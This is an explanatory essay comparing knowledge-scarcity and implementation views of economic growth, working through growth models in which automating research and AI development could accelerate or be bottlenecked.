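# Does intelligence limit economic growth? Scarce knowledge versus scarce implementation

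## The two views and the ideas needed to compare them

Economic growth is the rise in the goods and services that an economy produces. Statisticians usually measure it through gross domestic product (GDP), and in the United States GDP per person has grown by about 2% a year for well over a century. Economists disagree about what limits growth. On the knowledge-scarcity view, the main limit is the supply of new ideas and of minds able to produce them. On the implementation view, the main limit is what people need in order to use ideas: experiments, equipment, organisation, adoption, law and politics. Artificial intelligence has made the disagreement practical, because systems that can do research would greatly increase the supply of reasoning without necessarily increasing the supply of laboratories, power stations or willing customers.

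In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist at Stanford University, illustrates the implementation view with a city that lacks clean water. He had heard an engineer from a leading AI company suggest that advanced AI would soon provide drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. But engineers already know what a good municipal water system looks like. In his example, residents do not want to pay higher charges, unionised workers at the water authority fear for their jobs, business owners do not want the streets dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities and cannot raise taxes. In many poor countries, armed gangs also buy water where it is cheap, resell it at extortionate prices and threaten anyone who interferes. Fukuyama argues that a machine might understand all these obstacles and still have no means of overcoming them.

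Fukuyama adds that the city lacks "an implementation plan", but making a plan takes thought. Someone who works out a tariff that residents will accept, or a way to compensate the workers, has supplied knowledge. The example supports the implementation view only to the extent that the opponents hold power and profit from things as they are, so that no plan, however clever, would move them. That may well be true of the gangs, but it is less obviously true of the water charges.

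In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asks what would happen if intelligence became abundant. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of copies of an AI model, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. The copies work on their own for days or weeks. They have no bodies, but they can order materials, control laboratory equipment and give instructions to people. Amodei rejects both the idea that such a country would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

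### Where extra intelligence stops helping

Amodei looks for the truth between those extremes mainly by using the marginal return to intelligence, which is how much more people achieve when reasoning ability increases and all else stays fixed. He adapts the term from a standard idea about labour and capital. An air force needs planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does little good. Planes are then the binding constraint, the input whose increase would raise output most.

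The essay lists five things that can hold the return down:

- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system small errors multiply, so even a huge increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
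- **Constraints from people.** Laws, habits and governments have kept nuclear power and supersonic flight well below what their engineering allowed.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and each computation needs a minimum of energy.

Amodei expects intelligence to overcome most of these obstacles over time, though never physical laws. Researchers might use cells in a dish to learn what they now learn from live animals, build a larger accelerator, or help design a better system of clinical trials. So the return to intelligence could start low and rise as these obstacles are removed.

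Amodei thinks the return to intelligence is already high in biology. He guesses that powerful AI would speed up the field's major discoveries at least tenfold and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He argues from the history of such discoveries. A small number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind the gene-editing method CRISPR, but about 25 years passed before anyone saw its use. This is good evidence that ideas were scarce in that case, but weaker evidence about biology as a whole, because missed insights are more memorable than discoveries that had to wait for a better microscope.

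Fukuyama is more pessimistic about physical trial and error. Designers of real products try something, fail and modify it, and Fukuyama thinks no amount of intelligence could simulate material objects well enough to replace this process. He thinks people drew the wrong lesson from software, which a company can copy to a billion users without fabricating anything new. Amodei agrees that some minimum number of experiments is necessary, but expects AI to choose them better and run many at once. They therefore disagree about how many rounds of testing a problem needs, which surely differs between a drug, a battery and a bridge. A shortage of experiments is also, in a sense, a shortage of knowledge, but it belongs to the implementation view because more reasoning alone does not relieve it.

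Fukuyama also argues that the planet cannot support eight billion people at an American standard of living, and that at 10% annual growth China, America and Europe would soon run out of land, water and energy. The usual reply is that GDP measures value, which can grow faster than material use. An LED bulb gives the same light as an old filament bulb for a fraction of the electricity, and a better medicine may use no more material than a worse one. This answers the claim that resources set a fixed ceiling on output, but rapid growth would still be difficult in practice. If output grew by 10% a year and material use stayed flat, the material used per unit of output would have to fall by about 9% every year.

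Amodei concedes that he is less confident about growth in poor countries than about inventing technologies, because of corruption, weak institutions and the complexity of economies. His "dream scenario" for the developing world is growth of 20% a year, half from economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology, and he stresses that this would not happen by default. His optimism rests on a different reading of past success. East Asian economies grew at about 10% a year for long periods after planners chose a few effective policies, such as promoting exports, and choosing policies well takes intelligence. This still leaves Fukuyama's question of whether a government would adopt those policies.

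Some readers find even this too cautious. A critique on the online forum LessWrong, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, objects that the essay gives no reason why AI should stay only a little above the best humans for five to ten years. Amodei answers in a footnote that AI will probably help build better AI, but that factors other than intelligence will limit what the improvement achieves.

### Slow sectors and human bottlenecks

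In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) accepts optimistic forecasts of AI capabilities but still expects modest growth. One reason is the cost disease, which the economists William Baumol and William Bowen described in the 1960s. When some industries become much more productive, their products get cheaper, and the industries that have not improved take up a growing share of spending. Overall economic growth then depends increasingly on the industries that improve most slowly.

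The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input or product can replace another. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes a toy economy that produces only essays and buildings. AI speeds up writing but not construction. Because essays are poor substitutes for buildings, a hundredfold gain in writing might only double the size of the economy.

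A standard formula shows where such a figure can come from. Let W be the quantity of writing and C the quantity of construction, both starting at 1 and equally important at the start. If the elasticity is 0.5, total output is

Y = 2 / (1/W + 1/C).

Raising W to 100 gives an output of 1.98. Raising it without limit never gets output past 2. Other elasticities give very different results:

| Elasticity of substitution | Total output after writing rises 100-fold | Share of spending on construction |
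|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 2 times | 99% |
| 1 | 10 times | 50% |
| 2 | about 30 times | 9% |

In the first row, doubling the amount of writing again would raise output by half a percent, while doubling construction would almost double it. Construction has become the binding constraint, which economists call a weak link because it is an indispensable task whose slow progress holds back total output. In the last row, people readily substitute essays for buildings, and the fast sector comes to dominate the economy. In the real case, the fast input is reasoning. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year.

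In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Cowen guessed that the slow part of the American economy is about half of the total. Government consumption is perhaps 18%, healthcare almost 20% and education 6 or 7%, and the nonprofit sector brings the sum to half. That sum is probably too high, since many hospitals and universities are nonprofits and would be counted twice. Patel objected that the cost disease depends on a limited supply of workers, whereas AI could give every barbershop a thousand of them. Cowen replied that the principle is more general. If production needs five inputs and one becomes plentiful, the other four matter more and adding more of the first is worth less.

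In terms of the formula, Patel expects AI to multiply C as well as W, while Cowen expects there will always be something indispensable that AI cannot multiply quickly. *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), a post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, lists candidates including energy, regulation, data and "institutional sluggishness". Cowen, like Fukuyama, mentions water. Most of sub-Saharan Africa has no reliable clean supply, although the intelligence needed to provide one is not scarce.

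The bottleneck Cowen mentions most often is people. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the rate of drug approval would become the limit. He expects workers who dislike AI to be slow to use it, and opposition to grow once AI visibly changes how people live. Where humans and machines work together, the least capable member may limit how fast the whole team works, and soon that member will be the human. Patel pointed out that a farmer in 2000 BC could also have named bottlenecks, yet growth eventually became much faster. Cowen didn't deny this, but answered that the farmer would have been right to expect a long wait.

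Cowen estimates that AI will add about half a percentage point a year to growth. His first estimate, in Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023), was a quarter to half a point for the United States. In a keynote that appears in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he still expects growth to rise from about 2% to about 2.5%. AI models improved enormously in those three years, but his estimate barely moved. This is consistent with his argument that extra capability is largely wasted while other inputs limit growth. That argument also implies that progress in AI alone could hardly count as evidence against the estimate. Cowen describes the estimate as "very much a guess" and doubts that the standard growth models can supply a better one.

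### Growth rates, levels and productivity

Half a point of extra growth a year makes a large difference over decades because growth compounds. In Cowen's 2023 example, an income of $80,000 per person reaches almost $215,000 after 50 years at 2% annual growth, and almost $275,000 at 2.5%. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend thinking first about how rich a country will be at some date (its level of output) and then working out the growth rate. A country that becomes twice as rich in 15 years has grown by 4.7% a year. At 16.6% a year, it would be ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30. In 2026, Amodei spoke of growth of something like 10 to 15% a year, which is very far from Cowen's position.

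The distinction between rates and levels also matters for interpreting evidence. Suppose a country reforms its ports and, ten years later, output is 10% higher than it would have been without the reform. Growth is about one percentage point faster during the decade and then returns to its old rate, although the country stays richer. Removing a single obstacle usually has this kind of temporary effect on growth. Growth stays faster only if improvements keep coming, and a gain in one decade doesn't prove that they will.

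Economists measure improvements in method through total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. To calculate TFP growth, they subtract the contributions of labour and capital from output growth. If output rises by 3%, capital by 3% and labour by 1%, and capital earns a third of national income, then capital accounts for 1 percentage point of output growth and labour for about 0.7. The remaining 1.3 points or so are TFP growth. TFP rises both when someone invents a better process and when a badly run factory adopts one its competitors have used for decades. A rise in TFP alone is therefore not enough to tell which of the two views is right.

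### Ideas and objects

The theoretical case for the importance of ideas owes most to the economist Paul Romer. His 1990 paper *Endogenous Technological Change* built a model of growth on the fact that ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use one at once without using it up. Every workshop can use the same lathe design at the same time, though each needs its own lathe. A firm can double its output by building a second factory with identical machines and an equal workforce, without reinventing the product. If the design also improves, output more than doubles. A single discovery can raise production everywhere, which is why proponents of the knowledge-scarcity view place so much value on additional researchers.

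Nonrivalry also weakens one of Cowen's arguments. Cowen observes that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more, and infers that more intelligence would not raise productivity dramatically. But a wage reflects what an employer gains from a worker, and when an idea spreads to other firms and countries, most of its value may go to people who never paid its inventor. The wage evidence is therefore more convincing for ordinary work than for research.

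If anyone can use an idea, however, the existence of poor countries needs explaining. Romer (1993), in *Idea gaps and object gaps in economic development*, distinguishes between a nation that lacks physical objects, such as factories and roads, and one that lacks the knowledge used to create value in a modern economy. An object gap calls for investment, and an idea gap calls for contact with people who have the knowledge. Fukuyama's city has an object gap because it has no pipes, and the gap persists for political reasons. The comparison of the two views must therefore treat institutions separately. These are the laws, organisations and distribution of power that determine whether anyone builds the pipes.

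Nature could also limit growth. A 2017 working paper by Philippe Aghion and other economists compares researchers to fishermen whose skill AI might improve without changing what is in the pond. If the ideas left to find are few or of little use, neither more minds nor better institutions would keep growth high.

### What each view predicts

One way to test the two views is to ask what happens when only knowledge increases and laws and government stay the same, as when a firm receives expert advice or a country gains access to foreign designs. Output should rise clearly and fairly soon if knowledge is the main constraint, but if implementation is, it should rise little except in places that already had the money, skills and freedom to use what they learned.

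Suppose that institutions change and knowledge does not, as when a government lets farmers keep what they grow or opens a protected industry to competition. The implementation view implies a large gain, because useful methods were going unused. The knowledge-scarcity view also allows for a gain, but one that should fade as the country runs out of existing methods to adopt.

The results could support both views. In the formula above, knowledge and institutions can replace writing and construction, with both starting at 1. Doubling either one then raises output by a third, and doubling both doubles it. So a positive result for knowledge does not show that institutions are unimportant. It is more informative to compare the sizes of the two effects in the same kind of place.

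The kind of place matters because a frontier economy already uses the best available methods and needs new ideas to grow, while a catching-up economy can grow by adopting what others have invented. Patel cited China, which grew at around 10% a year for decades after Deng Xiaoping's reforms, as proof that bottlenecks can be overcome. Cowen replied that China had started from an income of about $200 per head. China's growth suggests that reform can put a great deal of existing knowledge to use, but foreign technology arrived during the same years, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of reform. It also provides little evidence about whether the United States could grow that fast.

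Poor countries do not catch up automatically either. Romer (1994) notes that between 1960 and 1985 they grew no faster on average than rich ones, while poor American states were gaining on rich ones. The states share a legal system and a capital market as well as a stock of ideas, so the contrast is consistent with either view.

Some people who otherwise agree differ in their time horizons. Moll and Imas regard growth above 10% as extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, but they make no claim about 2080 or 2100. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which discusses a paper by the growth economist Charles Jones, likewise predicts that the effects on total output will look modest for up to a couple of decades, even as AI advances rapidly. Amodei's forecasts cover the first five to ten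 years after powerful AI arrives. Slow growth over those years would be strong evidence against his timetable, but much weaker evidence against the claim that intelligence will eventually overcome the obstacles.

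## Growth models in which automated research speeds growth

How fast an economy can grow over the long run depends on how quickly people find new ideas. Economists describe this with an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of new ideas from research effort and the ideas already found. Most recent work on AI uses a version that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ / A^β

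Here A is the level of technology. For a whole economy that usually means TFP, and for a single field it could be the number of calculations a chip performs per dollar. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make technology grow twice as fast. Economists usually assume a value no higher than 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's results.

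The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. If β is 0, the next 1% improvement is always as easy as the last, and a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same rate for ever. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) notes that Romer's 1990 model makes this assumption. If β is above 0, steady growth takes more and more research. When λ is 1, a doubling of technology multiplies the research effort needed to maintain the same growth rate by 1.15 if β is 0.2, by 2 if β is 1, and by 8.6 if β is 3.1.

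### From researchers to machines

Technology grows at a constant rate only if R^λ and A^β grow equally fast. That means λ times the growth rate of R must equal β times the growth rate of A, so

long-run growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort. If λ is 1 and β is 3.1, a research workforce that grows by 3% a year supports technological growth of about 1% a year. If the workforce stops growing, technological growth slowly falls towards zero, however many researchers there are. These models are called semi-endogenous because research within the economy produces the ideas, but population growth, which the models take as given, determines the long-run growth rate.

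Because the constant θ has dropped out of the result, a tool that doubled every researcher's productivity would speed up growth only temporarily. The growth rate would double at first, but researchers would make the easier discoveries sooner and be left with harder ones. With β at 3.1, technology would end up about 25% above its old path, growing at its old rate. In this model, an AI that helps human researchers but never replaces them makes the world richer without raising the long-run growth rate.

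A country can use its output to build more machines that replace researchers, but it can't use it to enlarge its adult population by next year. This difference is central to Erdil and Besiroglu's case in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), where semi-endogenous models generally produce explosive growth once reinvesting output can increase labour.

To see why, suppose machines do all the work, in factories and in research, and output is A × K, where A is the level of technology and K is the number of machines. If the machines' owners reinvest a fixed share s of output, the number of machines grows at the rate s × A. Better technology therefore makes machines multiply faster, the extra machines do more research, and the research improves technology again. A high β slows this process but doesn't stop it, because every gain in A permanently raises the growth rate of machines. Gains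 in A have this effect because ideas are nonrival, so each new one raises the output of every machine.

Trammell and Korinek's literature review, *Economic growth under transformative AI*, concludes that machines able to do all production would greatly raise growth on their own. Automating research would speed up this transformation but might not cause it by itself. Full automation is an extreme assumption, so the practical question is how much automation is enough to greatly raise growth, and in which activities.

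### Feedback between software, chips and output

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several fields of research that improve one another. Two feedback loops drive growth in the model. In the technological loop, better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers. Some of these researchers design better chips, which can run still more researchers to improve the software. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more machines and more research, which raise output further.

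The strength of the loops depends on what happens after a small increase in effective machine labour, meaning the number of machines multiplied by the quality of their chips and software. Suppose it rises by 1%. If machines do a tenth of the tasks in software research, research effort there rises by about 0.1%. In the long run this raises the level of software by 0.1% divided by β, and better software counts as more machine labour. The same calculation applies to chips. General research, which improves methods in the rest of the economy, works less directly: it raises output, and the output pays for machines. Growth becomes explosive if the total that comes back is more than the original 1%:

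f(software)/β(software) + f(hardware)/β(hardware) + f(general)/(β(general) × labour share) + f(production) > 1

Each f is the share of human tasks that machines have taken over in that activity, and λ is 1. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, is about two thirds. It appears because better technology also attracts investment: a 1% rise in TFP eventually raises output by about 1.5% once firms have added the buildings and equipment that have become worthwhile. Davidson and colleagues put β at about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research. With every task automated, the four terms have these values:

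| Activity | Calculation | Return from 1% more machine labour |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 / 1 | 1.00% |
| Hardware research | 1 / 0.2 | 5.00% |
| General research | 1 / (3.1 × 2/3) | 0.48% |
| Production of goods and services | 1 | 1.00% |

The total is 7.48, so automating the same share of tasks everywhere crosses the threshold once that share exceeds 1/7.48, or about 13%. If machines work only in software and hardware research, the total is 6 and the required share is about 17%. For hardware research alone, it is 20%. Fully automating software research alone contributes exactly 1, which reaches the threshold but does not cross it, so growth would be steady without any increase in the number of people but would not accelerate.

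Partial automation still speeds growth below the threshold. If each increase leads to another half as large, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which adds up to 2. Any outside source of growth, such as a rising population, then has twice the effect it would have without this feedback. If each further increase is 0.9 times the last, the effect is ten times as large. The economy would therefore feel very different well before its growth met the model's definition of explosive.

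These thresholds are surprisingly low, mainly because of hardware. A β of 0.2 means that chip designers have needed only slightly more effort for each doubling of performance. If the true value were 0.4, hardware research alone would need 40% automation, and the economy-wide threshold would rise from 13% to 20%. The figures for hardware and general research match those of the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who measured research effort by spending on equipment as well as people. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that returns are lower when only labour increases. A chip company with ten times as many designers but no more test equipment would probably not get ten times the research.

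Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. They assumed that machines do all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. Output and technology then reach a singularity, the point at which the model's equations give infinite values, within six years. The formula shows why even 5% matters. Software contributes 1, hardware 0.25, production 0.05 and general research 0.02, for a total of 1.32. Most of the excess over the threshold comes from hardware.

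However, the simulation assumes that software research is completely automated, which is the hard part. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26% of research and development work at Anthropic in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. If that figure fairly measured f for software across the industry, it would add 0.26 to the total.

### Time, bottlenecks and actual use

The explosion condition shows whether growth would eventually accelerate, but not how soon. The speed depends on how quickly researchers turn ideas into new systems and owners turn output into new machines, so two economies with the same total of 1.05 could take very different times to double their growth rates. Hardware, the strongest term in the formula, is also among the slowest to improve in practice, since better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

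Equations like the one above treat feedback as continuous, so that each improvement immediately helps with the next, but researchers must train a model or manufacture a chip before they can use it. The philosopher Toby Ord examines this delay in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He proves that growth cannot reach infinity in finite time unless the time needed for each round of the loop shrinks towards zero, however large the gain in each round. If a round took three months, the six years of the simulation would allow 24 rounds, and a two-year chip cycle would allow three.

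This objection is weaker than it may appear, because very few people in the field expect anything to become infinite, and Ord's scenario is still dramatic. As AI takes over research, the rounds get shorter and growth accelerates until the rounds reach some minimum length. Growth then continues at a fast but constant rate before it levels off near some limit, such as what silicon chips can do or what can be learned from training data. The singularity in the simulation is therefore better understood as a sign of rapid acceleration than as a forecast for a particular year.

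The formula's second omission is that tasks may be poor substitutes for one another. Its fixed shares imply an elasticity of substitution of 1, so machines can make up for a shortage of human work in one part of research by doing vastly more of another. This is why 13% automation can have such large effects. With an elasticity below 1, as in the economy of essays and buildings, the tasks left to people become weak links, and the feedback weakens as the number of machines grows.

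Davidson and colleagues extend their model to cover this case and find that the result holds despite bottlenecks if further tasks are automated fast enough. To illustrate, suppose the elasticity is 0.5, machine labour is unlimited, and researchers move to whatever tasks machines cannot do. Research effort can then reach at most 4 times its all-human level when machines can do half the tasks, 100 times at 90%, and 10,000 times at 99%. This ceiling quadruples each time the share of tasks left to humans halves.

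If these halvings come at regular intervals, research effort can grow quickly but at a constant rate. For growth to keep accelerating, the halvings must come closer and closer together, or machines must take over the last human task. Better AI might do this by learning the remaining tasks sooner, but that depends on what the tasks are. AI may quickly learn to write code and check its speed, but take longer to learn to decide which problem is worth a year's work. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and Korinek, acknowledge that nobody has good data on which research tasks will remain difficult or how much they would hold back progress.

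Experiments could be a bottleneck even if machines did every mental task. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power, or compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research compute and cognitive labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other, but their results were inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers already predict the performance of large models from small ones, so experiments may not have to grow that much.

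Small differences in the elasticity can greatly change the speed-up. In an example from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the elasticity is about 0.83, and an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers makes software progress about 30 times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.5, as in the example of essays and buildings, the same supply would only double the pace. Both speed-ups are capped, but even a temporary thirtyfold speed-up would be enormous.

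The condition also depends on the tasks machines actually do, which may be far fewer than they could do. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish the two and note that regulation or slow diffusion could keep people in research jobs that machines could do as well and as cheaply. The implementation view enters the model through f, which stays low if a ministry requires human signatures or a laboratory keeps its old procedures, even when the AI is capable of more.

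Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve AI software, from broad abilities, which help with the rest of the economy's work. Software engineers can often check a proposed improvement in minutes, so AI may excel at this work first. The software loop could then accelerate with little effect on economic output. In the formula, f would approach 1 for software but stay near 0 for general research and production. Much of the economic loop would be missing, although a single AI company with growing revenue could still buy more chips and keep a smaller version of the loop going.

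### How uncertain the software figure is

Software matters most in the short run, because an AI company can use a better program immediately without waiting for new factories. It is also the case in which the model is most sensitive to error. When machines do all the research and their number and chips stay fixed, better software is the only source of extra research effort. R then rises in proportion to A, and the idea production function becomes

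growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, returns are above 1 and growth speeds up as software improves, whereas growth slows down if β is larger. Davidson and colleagues' value of about 1 is near the boundary between speeding up and slowing down.

Estimates of these returns fall on both sides of 1. Erdil and colleagues found returns of about 0.83 in computer chess by measuring how much less computing the program Stockfish needed over time to play equally well. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation that draws on the same study, uses 1.25 as the typical value across several kinds of software. A later analysis by Ho and Whitfill, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The 90% intervals, which Chan and colleagues reproduce, are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21,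 so only the third excludes a loop that fades out.

| Returns to software research | What it takes to reach the explosion threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.83 | All software research, plus about 3.5% of hardware research |
| 1 | All software research |
| 1.25 | 80% of software research |
| 1.9 | 53% of software research |

The first row is a reason not to put too much weight on the exact threshold for software alone. A little automation of chip design makes up for fairly poor returns in software, if the low β for hardware is right and people are willing to wait for the chips.

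The long-run equation above implies that researchers can estimate returns roughly by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues do this for AI. They assume that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls to a third each year and that research effort triples each year, so the return is 1. But the published estimates they list for software progress at leading AI companies range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, which would give returns of about 0.8 to 2.1 if research effort still tripled. The method also assumes steady growth, which would no longer hold if an explosion began.

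Research effort is just as hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each field, but a field's ideas often come from outside it. Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020 when its developers added neural networks, a technique that owed little to chess programmers. Erdil and colleagues report that in many cases no available measure of research effort explains progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. The data can therefore barely distinguish between the values on which the forecasts depend, though this does not mean that research is useless.

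Some errors probably make the published returns too high. Compute grew rapidly over the same years as the research workforce, and some software improvements work well only on very large systems, so estimates may credit researchers with gains that required more compute. Other errors lower the estimates. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and they treat a better AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. If a thousand mediocre researchers cannot replace one brilliant researcher, these estimates understate what better AI adds to research.

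Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress could accelerate if the parameter values are favourable. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that software efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months. After full automation, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 implies that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas the usual assumption is that researchers get in each other's way. With λ set to 1 and the same returns, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. With λ at 1 and the returns found in chess, each doubling would instead take about 16% longer than the last.

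The same uncertainty makes it hard to judge whether the loop is already sustaining itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, if returns were 1, each extra point of AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself. They estimate that the recent gain was at most about 9%, and think even that is very likely too high. If returns were 1.9, however, the required gain would be only about 8%. To narrow the range, they suggest that AI companies give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper alternative is to ask research managers how much faster they would move with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

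## Growth models in which the scarcest input sets the pace

In the simplest version of Davidson and colleagues' model, machines can make up for missing human work in one part of research by doing far more of another. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, growth economists at Stanford University, assume that machines can't do this. Every task in their model is a weak link, like the rubber O-ring seal that leaked and caused the space shuttle *Challenger* to explode in 1986. Better engines or computers would not have saved the shuttle.

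Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, write total output as

Y = (α₁Y₁^(−r) + α₂Y₂^(−r) + …)^(−1/r), where r = (1 − σ)/σ

Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task that people or machines do, each α is a task's weight, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0.5, then r is 1, and for two tasks with equal weights this is the formula for the economy of essays and buildings.

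Now suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at some of the tasks and everything else stays the same. Raising both sides to the power −r turns the formula into a simple sum:

Y^(−r) = α₁Y₁^(−r) + α₂Y₂^(−r) + …

In a competitive market, each term's share of this sum equals that task's share of total costs. If the tasks that AI takes over account for a share s of costs, their terms also make up a share s of the sum. These terms shrink to zero as the tasks become unlimited, because the exponent is negative. The sum falls to 1 − s times its old value, so output rises:

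new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. Workers earn about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. Cognitive work's share of GDP, s, is then one third.

| Elasticity σ | Output multiplied by, with infinite software (s = 2%) | Output multiplied by, with infinite cognitive work (s = 1/3) |
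|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 38 |

At Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity of substitution, 0.3, unlimited free software would make the economy less than 1% richer, and unlimited cognitive work would make it 19% richer. The paper prints 18% for the second figure, which appears to be an error. Conversable Economist reports a similar calculation by Charles Jones in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19%. That result fits an elasticity of 0.2, whereas an elasticity of 0.3 would give a gain of 35%.

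These gains are small partly because the calculation holds everything else fixed and assumes that the people who used to do the cognitive work stop working. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the number of workers in those jobs would double, and the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48% instead of 19%. Many would do the new jobs less well, as an accountant might if he became an electrician, so the true figure is probably between the two. Even 48% is a modest gain from infinite intelligence, though it would be an enormous change for any country if it happened within a decade.

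### Evidence on the elasticity

Jones and Tonetti base their low elasticity partly on studies of how readily firms replace workers with capital. A meta-analysis supports an average of 0.3, while two recent studies find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These figures are upper limits for σ because they reflect two responses to higher wages. A firm can buy more machines for the tasks machines already do, and it can give machines tasks that people used to do, but σ covers only the first response. The gain from infinite cognitive work still varies widely over this range, from 19% at 0.3 to almost 160% at 0.7.

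They also look at the share of income that goes to computers. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. Computers' share of income in American private business was about 3.7% before the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and 4.3% at its height, but has since fallen to 3.0%. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, its share should have risen as it became cheap.

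This is the Baumol effect, the cost disease in Cowen's argument, and a 2019 model of AI by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones already included it. In that model, machines steadily take over more tasks, which raises capital's share of income. But the tasks they already do become cheap and take up less of total spending, which lowers that share. The two effects can cancel out, so growth and capital's share both stay roughly constant through many decades of automation. The paper also shows that growth can become explosive if AI takes over every task in both production and research.

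The computer share fell by less than a third, which is surprisingly little. If computers had done only the tasks they did in 2000 while becoming a hundred times as productive as the rest of the economy, an elasticity of 0.3 would have reduced their share to almost nothing. Presumably businesses kept finding new uses for them. So the evidence for a low σ is also evidence that people can avoid its consequences by using machines for more tasks.

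### Automation since 1950

According to Jones and Tonetti, a firm gains nothing at first when it gives a task to a machine, because it switches at the point where the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving and people hardly improve. For example, a college graduate without a computer is probably no better at inverting a matrix today than a graduate was in 1950.

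Jones and Tonetti estimate that people did about 67% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 19% in 2023, which implies that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. This raised labour productivity because the same workforce could concentrate on fewer tasks. In their model the effect is 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 percentage points a year. Their measure of labour productivity grew by 2.3% a year, so automation accounts for more than all of that growth, which leaves at most −0.1 points for people getting better at their tasks and every other source of productivity growth.

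TFP grew by 1.2% a year, so better machines must account for all of that growth. Because machines earned only about 35% of income, their productivity had to grow at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers' productivity to have that much effect.

Jones and Tonetti then imagine that machines kept improving at their historical rate after 1950 but never took over another task. The tasks that machines did in 1950 would have become so cheap that further improvement hardly mattered, and 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. In farming, where machines already did more of the work, the loss would have been 28%. Faster tractors help a farm only until something else, perhaps picking fruit, takes up all the workers' time.

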